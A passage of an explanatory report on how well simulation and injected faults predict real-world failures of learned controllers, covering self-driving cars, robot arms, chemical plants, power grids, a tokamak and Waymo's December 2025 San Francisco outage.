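The arm's percentages fit only one split of the 20 test runs: 9 failures and 11 successes. The simulation alone predicted one of the nine failures, and the corrected predictor predicted eight. Of the 18 runs that the simulation alone expected to succeed, 8 failed, so its predictions of success were barely better than a coin toss. After the correction, 1 of the 10 runs expected to succeed failed. Nine failures are a small sample, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the share that the corrected predictor catches is 52% to 99.7%.

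The correction worked so well partly because each gap had one main cause that was easy to find. The real arm couldn't reach parts of the table that the simulated arm could. The simulator ignored tyre slip at high speed, so the real car failed at much lower speeds than the simulated one. Failures were also common, occurring in nearly half of the arm's test runs. If a machine fails once in 1,000 runs, 20 hardware runs have a 2% chance of including a failure for the model to learn from. The pedestrian crossing would be harder still, because each run involves up to 300 numbers and 20 runs would leave almost all of the possible combinations untested.

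### Altered camera images

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) interfered with the machine's sensors, which none of those experiments did. The machine was a one-sixteenth-scale car that used a camera and a neural network to stay on an 11-metre indoor track. They tested three networks, each under 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths. Software altered the images as the car drove, both on the real track and in a simulated copy, which gave 285 pairs of laps.

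Each lap got a severity score based on whether the car left the track, where, and whether it recovered. The scores matched in 58% of the pairs. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%.

The overall completion rates agreed much better than the individual results. The simulated car completed 88 of its 285 laps without leaving the track (31%), and the real car completed 79 (28%). But Stocco and colleagues list 86 settings in which the simulated car succeeded, and the real car failed in 25 of them. Part of the overall agreement came from errors in opposite directions. When the software changed brightness, contrast or saturation, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps and the real car 7. When it reduced the resolution, the simulated car completed 30 of 45 and the real car 35. This simulator seems to predict the field failure rate well, but it is less reliable for predicting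 whether the real car will repeat a particular pass.

The team also tested adversarial images, which contain a faint pattern computed to push the steering one way. In 36 comparisons, the real car did better than the simulated one 16 times and never did worse. Real camera images are noisier, which probably weakens the pattern. Under ordinary conditions, the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the track, but the cars' positions on the road differed. An engineer who tested only the networks' outputs would have concluded that the simulator was accurate. Stocco and colleagues suspect that the positions differed because of friction, battery voltage, sudden changes in light, and the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels.

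The researchers found an easy way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the real car. They ran each network many times on the same image, randomly switching off some of its connections each time, and used the spread of the answers to measure its uncertainty. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the 86 passes would have caught 21 of the 25 failures on the real car. They chose the cut-off using the same data, so it might work less well on a new car.

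The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the simulator. The researchers trained each network separately for the simulator and the real track, so each comparison is between two different controllers, and some of the mismatches may come from training. They also ran each setting only once in each environment. Repeats of the hesitating pedestrian scenario varied enough that some of the disagreement is probably due to chance.

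Even on the real track, the fog was a filter applied to an image. Testers who use such filters in place of bad weather need to know whether networks that cope with them also cope with changes that software didn't produce. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as blur, simulated fog and adversarial patterns. Others used unmodified images from new sources, such as newly collected photographs or video frames.

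More accurate classifiers generally do better on changed images too, so the researchers had to separate robustness from plain accuracy. They did this with effective robustness,

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on the standard images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed ones, and β(acc₁) is what ordinary classifiers with the same standard accuracy achieve on the changed ones. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on standard images and 76% on changed ones. If ordinary classifiers that score 90% typically drop to 80%, its effective robustness is −4 percentage points, even though 76% might be the best score in the table.

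Measured this way, robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial patterns gained 5 to 7 points of effective robustness across neighbouring video frames. But the training made them less accurate overall, and on average they did worse on those frames than the same kind of network without it. Only training on larger and more varied data helped against several natural changes. In Taori and colleagues' examples for newly collected photographs and video frames, the gain was one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

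These are classifiers of still images from 2020 or earlier, and a car that misreads one frame may recover on the next. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a network that passes a test in simulated fog will also work in real fog. The filter can show that a network is fragile, but a network that passes may only have learned to handle the filter.

### Ranking robots

How well a simulator ranks controllers can depend on a few of its settings. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran nine navigation models on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory with obstacles, and in a simulated 3D scan of the same room. Across the nine models, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is no such relation.

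Much of the mismatch came from how the simulator handled collisions with walls. The simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, and some models had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but the real robot stopped on contact. After the researchers adjusted a few of the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. When models were ranked by a score that rewards short routes as well as success, the adjustments reduced the number of pairs that simulation put in the wrong order from 9 to 5 out of 36.

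With nine models, a correlation of 0.844 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues also chose the settings because they gave the highest correlation, so the figure would probably be lower for nine new models. The experiment contained no sensor faults, and the researchers had removed one. The robot's own wheel and motion sensors misjudged its position by about 40 centimetres, twice the distance that counted as reaching the goal, so the researchers replaced its arm with a laser scanner, which reduced the error to 7 centimetres. This made the comparison cleaner, but a robot in service with the original sensors would still have the larger error.

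Recent work on robot arms reports higher correlations. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, tested in conditions that differed from training to varying degrees. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated results with 752 real picking tasks and reports 0.96, or 0.98 for the order of the policies alone. Its correlations for opening and closing, which had fewer real runs, are positive but more uncertain. *MolmoSpaces* also simulates poor lighting, noise in the robot's joints and a partly blocked camera, but its reported correlations are for ordinary picking, opening and closing.

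High correlations are easier to get when the policies differ widely in quality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* warns that the usual correlation coefficient becomes unstable when the real success rates are close together. A developer comparing this month's version with last month's is in exactly that position. An alternative is the mean maximum rank violation,

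MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × Vᵢⱼ,

where Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and Vᵢⱼ is 1 if simulation puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 78% and 40% of the time. If simulation swaps the first two, the score is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/3, or about 0.01. If it reverses the whole order, the score is about 0.39. A mistake between two nearly equal policies therefore costs almost nothing.

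The largest recent comparison, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), uses a video generator as the simulator. It adapts Google DeepMind's Veo model to generate what the robot's four cameras would see next, given a picture of the scene and the robot's planned movements. The policy responds to the generated images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. The study compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded.

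They then used an image editor to put a coloured cloth in the background, add a small or large soft toy, or replace the object to be picked up with an unfamiliar one. Afterwards they recreated the edited scenes with real cloths, toys and objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm and the unfamiliar object the most, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, though the correlation rests on only a handful of points. The result doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues, because the real change here was a copy of the artificial one, whereas they asked whether robustness to an artificial change predicts robustness to a different, natural one.

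The same team also looked for unsafe behaviour, which few paired experiments do. In one simulated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it. Both happened again when the researchers staged the scenes with props. This shows that such a simulator can find real hazards, but Choromanski and colleagues do not report how many simulated hazards failed to recur or how many real ones the simulator missed. The simulator also has obvious faults, such as an object appearing out of nowhere in one video while the gripper is handling another object.

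The ranking results cover mostly ordinary tasks, with some unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. They may not extend to safety, since Peng and colleagues found almost no correlation between violation rates in simulation and on real machines.

### Why outages are almost never part of a paired experiment

Running the same scenario in simulation and on a real machine can show that a simulated failure also happens in reality, and can reveal something the simulator's builders left out, such as an arm's reach or a wall that stops the robot. With enough repeats, it also gives a rate of agreement for similar scenarios, but that rate may not hold for others. A simulator that models a hesitating pedestrian well may still be inaccurate at a junction where the signals have failed, because the outcome there depends on how a dozen human drivers behave.

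The most obvious reason researchers haven't staged an outage with real cars is cost. Tang and colleagues note that most studies of driverless-car testing stay in simulators because real-world tests are expensive. A test with one car and one dummy took eight people, and recreating an outage would involve many cars, dark signals over a wide area, other drivers and remote-assistance staff.

Researchers also have good scientific reasons to keep such things out. Stocco and colleagues left other traffic off their track so that any failure would be due to lane-keeping, and Kadian and colleagues gave their robot a better position sensor for a similar reason. But in an outage, the interactions that researchers remove are likely to cause much of the trouble.

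The paired experiments described here each tested one machine at a time, and even a test with a few machines may show no sign of a problem that arises with many. In an invented example, 20 staff answer requests from cars, and each request takes 30 seconds. If five cars ask at once, each gets its answer in 30 seconds, but if 1,000 ask at once, the staff clear 40 requests a minute and the last car waits 25 minutes. No queue forms until more than 20 cars ask at once, so a test with five cars would not reveal the delay, however careful the measurements.

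Operators could still run parts of an outage both in simulation and on real machines. They could have real staff answer requests from 1,000 simulated cars, measure how long each answer takes, and use those delays in tests of a single real car at a dark junction. After a real outage, they could also simulate the event with the timings that actually occurred, as Fremont and colleagues did with their track recordings. That would yield one pair of simulated and real results per outage, and only the operator has the logs needed to produce it.

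## Injected faults and plant trials of learned controllers

Fault injection is much easier than staging an outage, because the tester only has to overwrite a signal on its way to the controller, in a simulator or on the real equipment. But real faults may look different from the injected ones.

### One tank and six faults

An invented water tank shows what the common sensor faults do to a control loop. The tank is 3 metres high, with a floor area of 10 square metres. About 1 cubic metre of water flows in every minute, and a learned controller adjusts the outlet valve to keep the level at 2 metres. From clean training data it has learned roughly this rule:

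outflow = measured inflow + 2 × (measured level − 2),

with flows in cubic metres per minute and the level in metres. If the level is 10 cm too high, the valve lets out an extra 0.2 cubic metres a minute, and most of the error is gone within ten minutes.

| Fault in the level sensor | What the controller does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: reads 30 cm low | Keeps the reading at 2 m | The true level settles at 2.3 m |
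| Slow drift: the reading falls behind by 1 cm an hour | Keeps the reading at 2 m | The tank overflows after about 100 hours |
| Stuck at 2 m | Matches the outflow to the measured inflow | No harm if the flow meter is exact; an overflow after about 8 hours if it reads 2% low |
| Dropout, with zeros in place of the missing values | Closes the outlet | The tank overflows in 10 minutes |
| Delay of 8 minutes or more | Corrects errors that have already changed | The level swings up and down, further each time |

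The controller removes a fifth of the error per minute. A loop of this kind becomes unstable when that rate times the delay exceeds π/2, so the limit for the delay is 7.9 minutes.

The sixth fault is a disagreement between two sensors. Suppose the controller reads two level sensors in the tank, and they always agreed in the training data. Equal weights fit that data perfectly, but so does 1.7 times the first reading minus 0.7 times the second, and no test with clean signals can tell the two controllers apart. If the first sensor drifts by 1 cm an hour, the controller with equal weights overflows the tank after 200 hours and the other after 59.

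Measures of uncertainty don't necessarily reveal a drifting sensor. While a single sensor drifts, its reading stays at 2 metres, the most common value in the controller's training data, so if developers estimate uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several networks, the networks will probably agree. A conventional controller with one drifting sensor would overflow the tank too, but an engineer chose its weights and can look them up.

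### What voting, checks and a fallback catch

With three level sensors, the plant can send the controller the median reading. The median stays close to the two good readings if one sensor drifts, but if two drift together, perhaps because the same deposit is building up on both, the median drifts with them and the tank again overflows after 100 hours. Shared causes therefore limit how much this kind of voting helps, and reliability engineers describe them with the beta factor.

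Plausibility checks catch the cruder faults. If neither pipe can carry more than 2 cubic metres a minute, the level can't change by more than 20 cm a minute, so a reading that falls instantly from 2 metres to zero must be false. A reading that doesn't flicker for ten minutes is probably stuck. Drift is harder to catch, even by comparing the change in level with inflow minus outflow. A drift of 1 cm an hour corresponds to only 0.1 cubic metres an hour. Since 60 cubic metres pass through the tank each hour, a 1% error in one flow meter is six times as large as the drift.

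When a check fails, a conventional controller can take over, but it makes the same mistake as the learned controller if both read the same sensor. A separate float switch that shuts the inlet at 2.7 metres would prevent every overflow in the table. The checks can also be faulty, as they were on Qantas Flight 72. Testers therefore learn more by injecting each fault twice, once into the trained model alone and once into the whole system with its checks and fallback switched on.

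### Five thousand random faults and 561 chosen ones

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulated driving to compare random faults with deliberately chosen ones in two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. In one experiment, they flipped random bits in the graphics processor running DriveAV, in 2,400 runs across three motorway scenarios. About 1.9% of the injected faults changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering. None caused a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of the nearest obstacle ahead or straying 80 cm from the centre of the lane.

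The 3/n rule puts the chance that such a fault causes a hazard in those scenarios below about 0.13%. The chance is low partly because the software recalculates its commands several times a second, so a good command soon replaces a bad one. Another 7.35% of the faults made the software crash or hang. Jha and colleagues expect backup systems to handle those cases but did not test any.

Faults that last longer are more dangerous. The team also corrupted signals for 10 to 100 frames in a row, at 7.5 frames a second. In one run, a false throttle command lasted 30 frames (four seconds), but the car braked afterwards and stayed safe. In another, a fault of the same length came so late that the car could not stop in time.

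The researchers then looked for single faults that would cause a hazard by themselves. They had 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, and could inject each one at any of 2,400 moments in an urban scenario. That makes 98,400 combinations per scenario, and running them all at nine minutes each would take 615 days. To narrow them down, the team used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how an error in one part of the system affects the others. It predicts the safety margin

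δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the clear distance to the nearest object and d_stop is the car's stopping distance. A fault is worth testing if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

In three urban scenarios with Apollo, this search produced 561 candidate faults, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard when simulated. They clustered in 68 of the 7,200 moments, typically just after the car detected a pedestrian or as it began to brake. In the scenario where all other vehicles were in a different lane, the search found no dangerous single fault.

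Counting all three scenarios and the 54 hours spent simulating the candidates, the search by Jha and colleagues gives a gain in speed of about 760 times. This is very useful, though smaller than the 3,690 times they report. Their figure compares four hours of searching with 615 days, but the 615 days cover only one scenario and the four hours leave out the simulations.

The random tests used milder faults than the search, as well as timing them badly, so the contrast between the two methods is less clear-cut than it looks. The team reports that 5,000 random experiments over several weeks found no hazard. If those experiments had drawn from the same list of faults as the search, about eight should have been hazardous, because at least 460 of the 295,200 combinations were. But nearly half of them were bit flips in the other driving system, and most of those never affected a command.

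Neither the 82% nor the zero is a field failure rate. For that, someone would need to know how often a real processor fault produces full throttle and how often the car is in one of the vulnerable moments. The experiments are better evidence about design. When the researchers corrupted Apollo's lane detection, 43% of runs brought the car closer to an obstacle or further off centre than in any fault-free run. DriveAV coped better with the same fault, partly because it has a separate network that looks for free space on the road. (The two systems drove different scenarios, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios.)

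### Simulated chemical plants

Many studies of process control use the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, a separator and a stripper. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes a version with 41 measurements and 12 adjustable quantities. The simulator shuts the plant down if the reactor's true pressure reaches 3,000 kPa or its true temperature reaches 175°C. A real shutdown system relies on sensors, which can be wrong, so sensor-fault tests on this version overstate how well a real plant's shutdown system would work. The study runs 13 abnormal scenarios and injects no sensor or actuator faults.

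Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, did inject faults. They added sensor noise and sticking valves to the Tennessee Eastman plant, and noise, delay and drift to a simulated paper machine. Their method decides whether a trained controller is safe enough to use:

1. Simulate the controller under various combinations of faults, mostly near the border between those it can handle and those it can't. This takes about 150 runs.
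2. Have a neural network estimate from these runs whether the controller would fail too often in service.
3. Add a safety margin to the estimate, based on how far the network underestimated the risk of 500 other controllers.
4. Accept the controller if the total is at most 5%, reject it if the estimate alone is above 5%, and otherwise abstain and leave the plant to a conventional controller.

The margin is right only for an assumed mix of conditions, here 70% normal and 30% stressful. When the real mix matched this, 4.4% of decisions to accept were wrong, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method. When the real mix differed from the assumed one by 10%, the rate rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2%, but recalibrating in a real plant requires data on the faults that occur there.

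A moderate error in the fault distribution thus more than quadrupled the rate of wrong decisions. The "real" conditions in both plants were also simulated, and Jang and colleagues say their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator. Abstaining is risky too, because a conventional controller of the kind they use as the fallback scored 11.2% on the same measure.

### An opponent that cuts power lines

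In the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, competitors write programs that operate a simulated electricity grid while an "opponent" disconnects lines. Grid operators plan for the loss of any single line (the N-1 problem), and the opponent is meant to make learned controllers robust to such losses.

The organisers had to choose the opponent's fault distribution. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) restricted faults to lines that also undergo maintenance, so that the competition would not be too difficult. In the 2020 contest, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the opponent cut one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The organisers of the 2021 contest made heavily loaded lines more likely targets, because such lines are generally the most prone to failure, but still allowed only one cut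 at a time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains that an overly aggressive opponent could make the contest unrealistic and discourage people from taking part.

These rules are sensible for a contest, but a storm can bring down several lines at once. A grid with 100 lines has 4,950 possible pairs of failed lines, and a contest that cuts one line at a time tests none of them. The opponent also doesn't alter the measurements, so a good score isn't evidence that a program can cope with false readings. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that earlier studies found standard learned controllers vulnerable to attacks that add noise to their observations.

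### Training on injected faults

Developers can also inject faults during training, so that the controller learns to handle them. *FT-WBC* (2026), which is about walking robots with arms, reports that this training is far from sufficient by itself, because the controller can't directly detect a failed motor. It adds a second network that estimates the fault from the robot's last few movements. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) reports that, on a simulated humanoid, corrections applied during operation worked better than training with faults. Both papers propose an added component, so their findings against training alone may be biased.

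Passing a test on a fault proves little if the controller was trained on that fault, as with any other scenario, so testers need to keep some kinds of fault out of training.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Software engineers have studied whether injected programming faults resemble real ones. An injected fault is a poor stand-in for a real one if the developers' own tests would have caught it, because such faults rarely reach the field. *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010) inserted more than 40,000 faults into a database system and ran its real test suite about 2 million times. It concluded that the tests would realistically have caught 15% of the faults. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) proposed a classifier that removes such faults automatically.

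Removing faults that testing would catch makes the remaining set more realistic, but a fault that could escape testing isn't necessarily one that programmers often make. The filter also has no obvious counterpart for sensor faults, because sensors keep failing after release however good the tests were. Injected sensor faults have to be compared with maintenance records and operating data instead.

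The cooling plants that Luo and colleagues describe had missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck readings and slow drift, so the faults that testers usually inject do occur in practice. But the real faults also had features that a simple test would leave out. When a technician recalibrated the drifting chiller thermometers, their readings jumped. In the invented tank, recalibrating the sensor after 50 hours of drift would raise the reading from 2 to 2.5 metres at once, and the controller would double the outflow, causing a surge downstream that a test injecting only the drift would miss.

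Where the tester injects the fault matters too. Luo and colleagues' system fills short gaps in its readings with an earlier value, so the controller receives a stuck reading instead of a gap. Deleting a value after that step would test a fault that normally never reaches the controller.

Real sensors also fail in groups. Shared events caused more than a quarter of the hidden dangerous transmitter failures that Hauge and colleagues reviewed, and tests that inject one fault at a time miss these failures. Luo and colleagues list the kinds of fault they found, which can help testers choose realistic faults to inject, but they don't report how often each kind occurred.

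### Four years on a distillation column

A learned controller has been running a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since January 2022. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, formerly part of JSR, and the automation company Yokogawa developed the controller with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Previously, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible.

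Yokogawa (2022) reports that before the trial, engineers trained the controller on a plant simulator and compared its decisions with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. They then ran it on live data without letting it act, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators reviewed the controller's recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active after the controller took over, fixed rules limited its actions, and operators could switch it off.

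The first trial lasted 35 days and included rain and snow. After a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for most of a year while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that no problems occurred, that the controller still worked after modifications to the plant, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

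All of this comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. If the claim is accurate, the controller has handled ordinary variation in weather and raw materials well. By the 3/n rule, four years of continuous running without a failure would put the failure rate below about one every 16 months.

None of these accounts includes a failed sensor, a stuck valve or a power cut, or records how often the interlocks and fixed rules intervened. Such faults have probably happened. If the controller relies on ten instruments and each drifts once in ten years (an invented rate), about four would have drifted by now. The phrase "without model-related problems" could still be true even if the model handled those drifts badly and an interlock or an operator dealt with the result.

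### Real faults without a simulator

DeepMind, Google and Trane had no accurate simulator for their two cooling trials, so they could hardly test faults in advance. They had less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller, which had kept many settings constant, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load while ignoring the controller's actions. Measuring the usual prediction error didn't reveal this, because the predictions were good as long as the settings stayed the same.

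The team therefore wrote a few dozen checks based on engineering knowledge. One tested whether the predicted energy use changed by the right amount when the chilled-water setting moved half a degree from 42°F. The combined score on these checks became the main factor in deciding whether to use a new model. The checks test whether the model has learned how the plant behaves, and the examples Luo and colleagues give all assume that the sensors are correct.

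At each site, the learned and rule-based controllers alternated daily for three months. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the faulty readings occurred naturally. The learned controller stayed within its limits about as often as the rule-based one.

The team also retrained the model every day, so the roughly 45 days of learned control at each site used a series of slightly different models. No version had a long record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

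### Broken sensors on a tokamak

A tokamak is an experimental fusion machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The controller reads 114 magnetic sensors, some of which may be out of order on a given day, and adjusts the magnet coils' power supplies to keep the plasma in the required shape.

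In every training run, each sensor had a 30% chance of being masked, so that the controller received an average value in place of the sensor's reading. The researchers then tested the controller in simulation on 120 plasma shapes, masking the same sensors that had been broken in real sessions at DIII-D. It did nearly as well as a controller trained specifically for that set of broken sensors. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing injected faults with real ones.

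However, the simulation represented the real faults only as a list of missing sensors. Before each experiment at DIII-D, staff identify the unusable sensors, and the controller receives average values for them, so it doesn't have to recognise a sensor that is sending false values. The set of missing sensors also stayed the same throughout each training run, although the paper notes that sensors can fail partway through an experiment.

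The masking treated the sensors as independent too. On average, about 34 of the 114 were missing, scattered at random. If ten particular sensors share a cable, the chance that all ten are masked in one training run is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Training lasted a million steps, with up to 1,000 in each run, so the controller probably never trained with all ten missing. It might still handle their loss, but the 30% masking rate is no evidence that it would.

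The controller also ran on the real machine and carried out two changes of plasma shape. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Next Step Fusion, give only a qualitative description of how well it followed the targets. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes an earlier controller for the same machine. Its developers tested it outside its training conditions by varying the heating power, which disturbs the plasma but leaves the sensors intact.

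### The comparison nobody has published

No published study seems to have injected faults into a learned controller before release and then compared the results with the faults the same controller met in service. The cooling team had real faults but no simulator to inject them in beforehand. The tokamak team had a list of sensors that had actually failed, but tested those failures in simulation.

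ENEOS and Yokogawa are probably best placed to make the comparison, because they have a simulator, a controller and four years of operating records. They would need to know when each fault began and what the true value was, which a technician can often establish at the next calibration. They could then inject the same fault in the simulator and see whether the controller responds as it did in the plant. But if four sensors had drifted and the simulator predicted the controller's response correctly all four times, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that its predictions are right at least 47% of the time. A useful estimate would require records from many plants.

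## Case reports of outages and conflicting sensor inputs

Regulators or accident investigators usually get involved when a failure blocks streets or injures people. Their reports sometimes record what the designers had expected, so readers can see which expectation was wrong.

### San Francisco without traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. When a Waymo taxi sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, it waits at the junction until it gets an answer. Waymo says it introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages.

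Waymo's remote-assistance system relied on someone answering quickly. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Most of the timeline comes from Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The rest comes from the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, which appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

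| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor reports a Waymo car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that the locations he reported are clear |

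Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars were in the affected area at some point, and they had 1,593 stoppages, about two per car. California's regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Both SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

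Over 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other 60 or so, someone had to retrieve the car, and in two of those cases it was a first responder. Waymo adds that congestion and erratic drivers caused some of the stoppages, so not all of them were at dark signals. Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 therefore doesn't give a failure rate for dark signals.

SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A 2024 state law gave operators until July 2026 to start connecting such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

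Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed the emergency hotline. The outage was therefore what reliability engineers call a common cause, because on the same afternoon it increased the number of requests, tied up the people who answer them and the hotline, and cut power at Waymo facilities.

Accounts differ on when the problems began. Waymo reported in its filing that the cars had no notable problems in the first hours, while the city's director of emergency management recalled problems "almost immediately". She may have been counting from nightfall, when traffic became gridlocked.

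### How a fleet overloads its remote staff

Suppose 70 assistants are free and each request takes one minute, so they can clear 70 requests a minute. If 800 cars each reach a dark signal every three minutes, there are about 267 encounters a minute. The assistants fall behind once more than 26% (70/267) of encounters prompt a request.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because waiting cars don't reach any more signals. If half of all encounters prompt a request, the queue settles when 380 cars are stopped and 420 are moving. The moving cars reach 140 signals a minute and send 70 requests, the most the assistants can clear. A request then takes 380/70, or 5.4 minutes.

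| Encounters that prompt a request | Requests per minute at first | Cars stopped once the queue settles | Minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 26 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 53 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 80 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 133 | 380 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 267 | 590 | 8.4 |

A test of one car at one dark signal gives the same result in every row of this table. An assistant is free and answers after a minute, so the car drives on well before the two minutes that would count as a stoppage. The car would pass every time even if testers repeated the test a thousand times, one run after another.

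Small outages are hardly more informative. With the same assumed figures, 200 cars reach about 67 dark signals a minute, so 70 assistants could keep up even if every encounter prompted a request. Waymo's good field experience in smaller outages was therefore weak evidence of how its system would perform in a large one.

Testing a single car could still have shown what share of dark signals prompt a request. If 50 out of 100 crossings at varied junctions had prompted one, the 95% confidence interval would be about 40% to 60%, well above the 26% at which the queue starts. Someone would then have had to multiply the share by the size of the fleet. The share could also be higher in a real blackout than in a test, because every nearby junction is dark and human drivers behave less predictably.

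The assumed 267 encounters a minute is almost certainly too high for 20 December. The 7,000 crossings average about 11 a minute over 11 hours, or about 20 a minute if all of them came before Waymo suspended service. Seventy free assistants could easily have handled 20 requests a minute, so either far fewer were free for San Francisco, requests took longer than a minute, or the requests came in a short burst in the early evening. If 15 assistants were free and each request took two minutes (these figures are also invented), they could handle 7.5 requests a minute. At 20 encounters a minute, they would be overloaded if more than 38% of encounters prompted a request.

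Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their remote assistants intervene, and all seven refused to answer. According to Particle News, Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve most of their requests for help before a human responds, so the number of requests overstates the assistants' workload.

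The calculation also leaves out the cars' effect on each other. Smith, a law professor, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If the second car in a line gets its answer first, it still can't move, so the minute the assistant spent on it is wasted. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. He attributes part of the problem to treating each car as independent, as a one-car test does.

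### Whether the cars or the company failed

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. By Waymo's timeline, that would have been almost an hour before it did.

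Software and management are harder to separate than this suggests, because the cars' software made them wait in a traffic lane. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, not Level 4. A tester who accepts his view would fail the car for waiting at the junction, even with an assistant on the way.

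Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the worked example, doubling the staff to 140 would raise the threshold from 26% to 52% of encounters. But extra staff help only while the cars can reach them. Smith notes that if the outage had also taken down all wireless communication, the cars would have had no remote assistance. Losing communication as well is a separate stress scenario, and an earthquake could easily cause it.

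William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, concludes the opposite, that the cars should have been free to go without first sending a request. Waymo has moved some way in this direction. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert.

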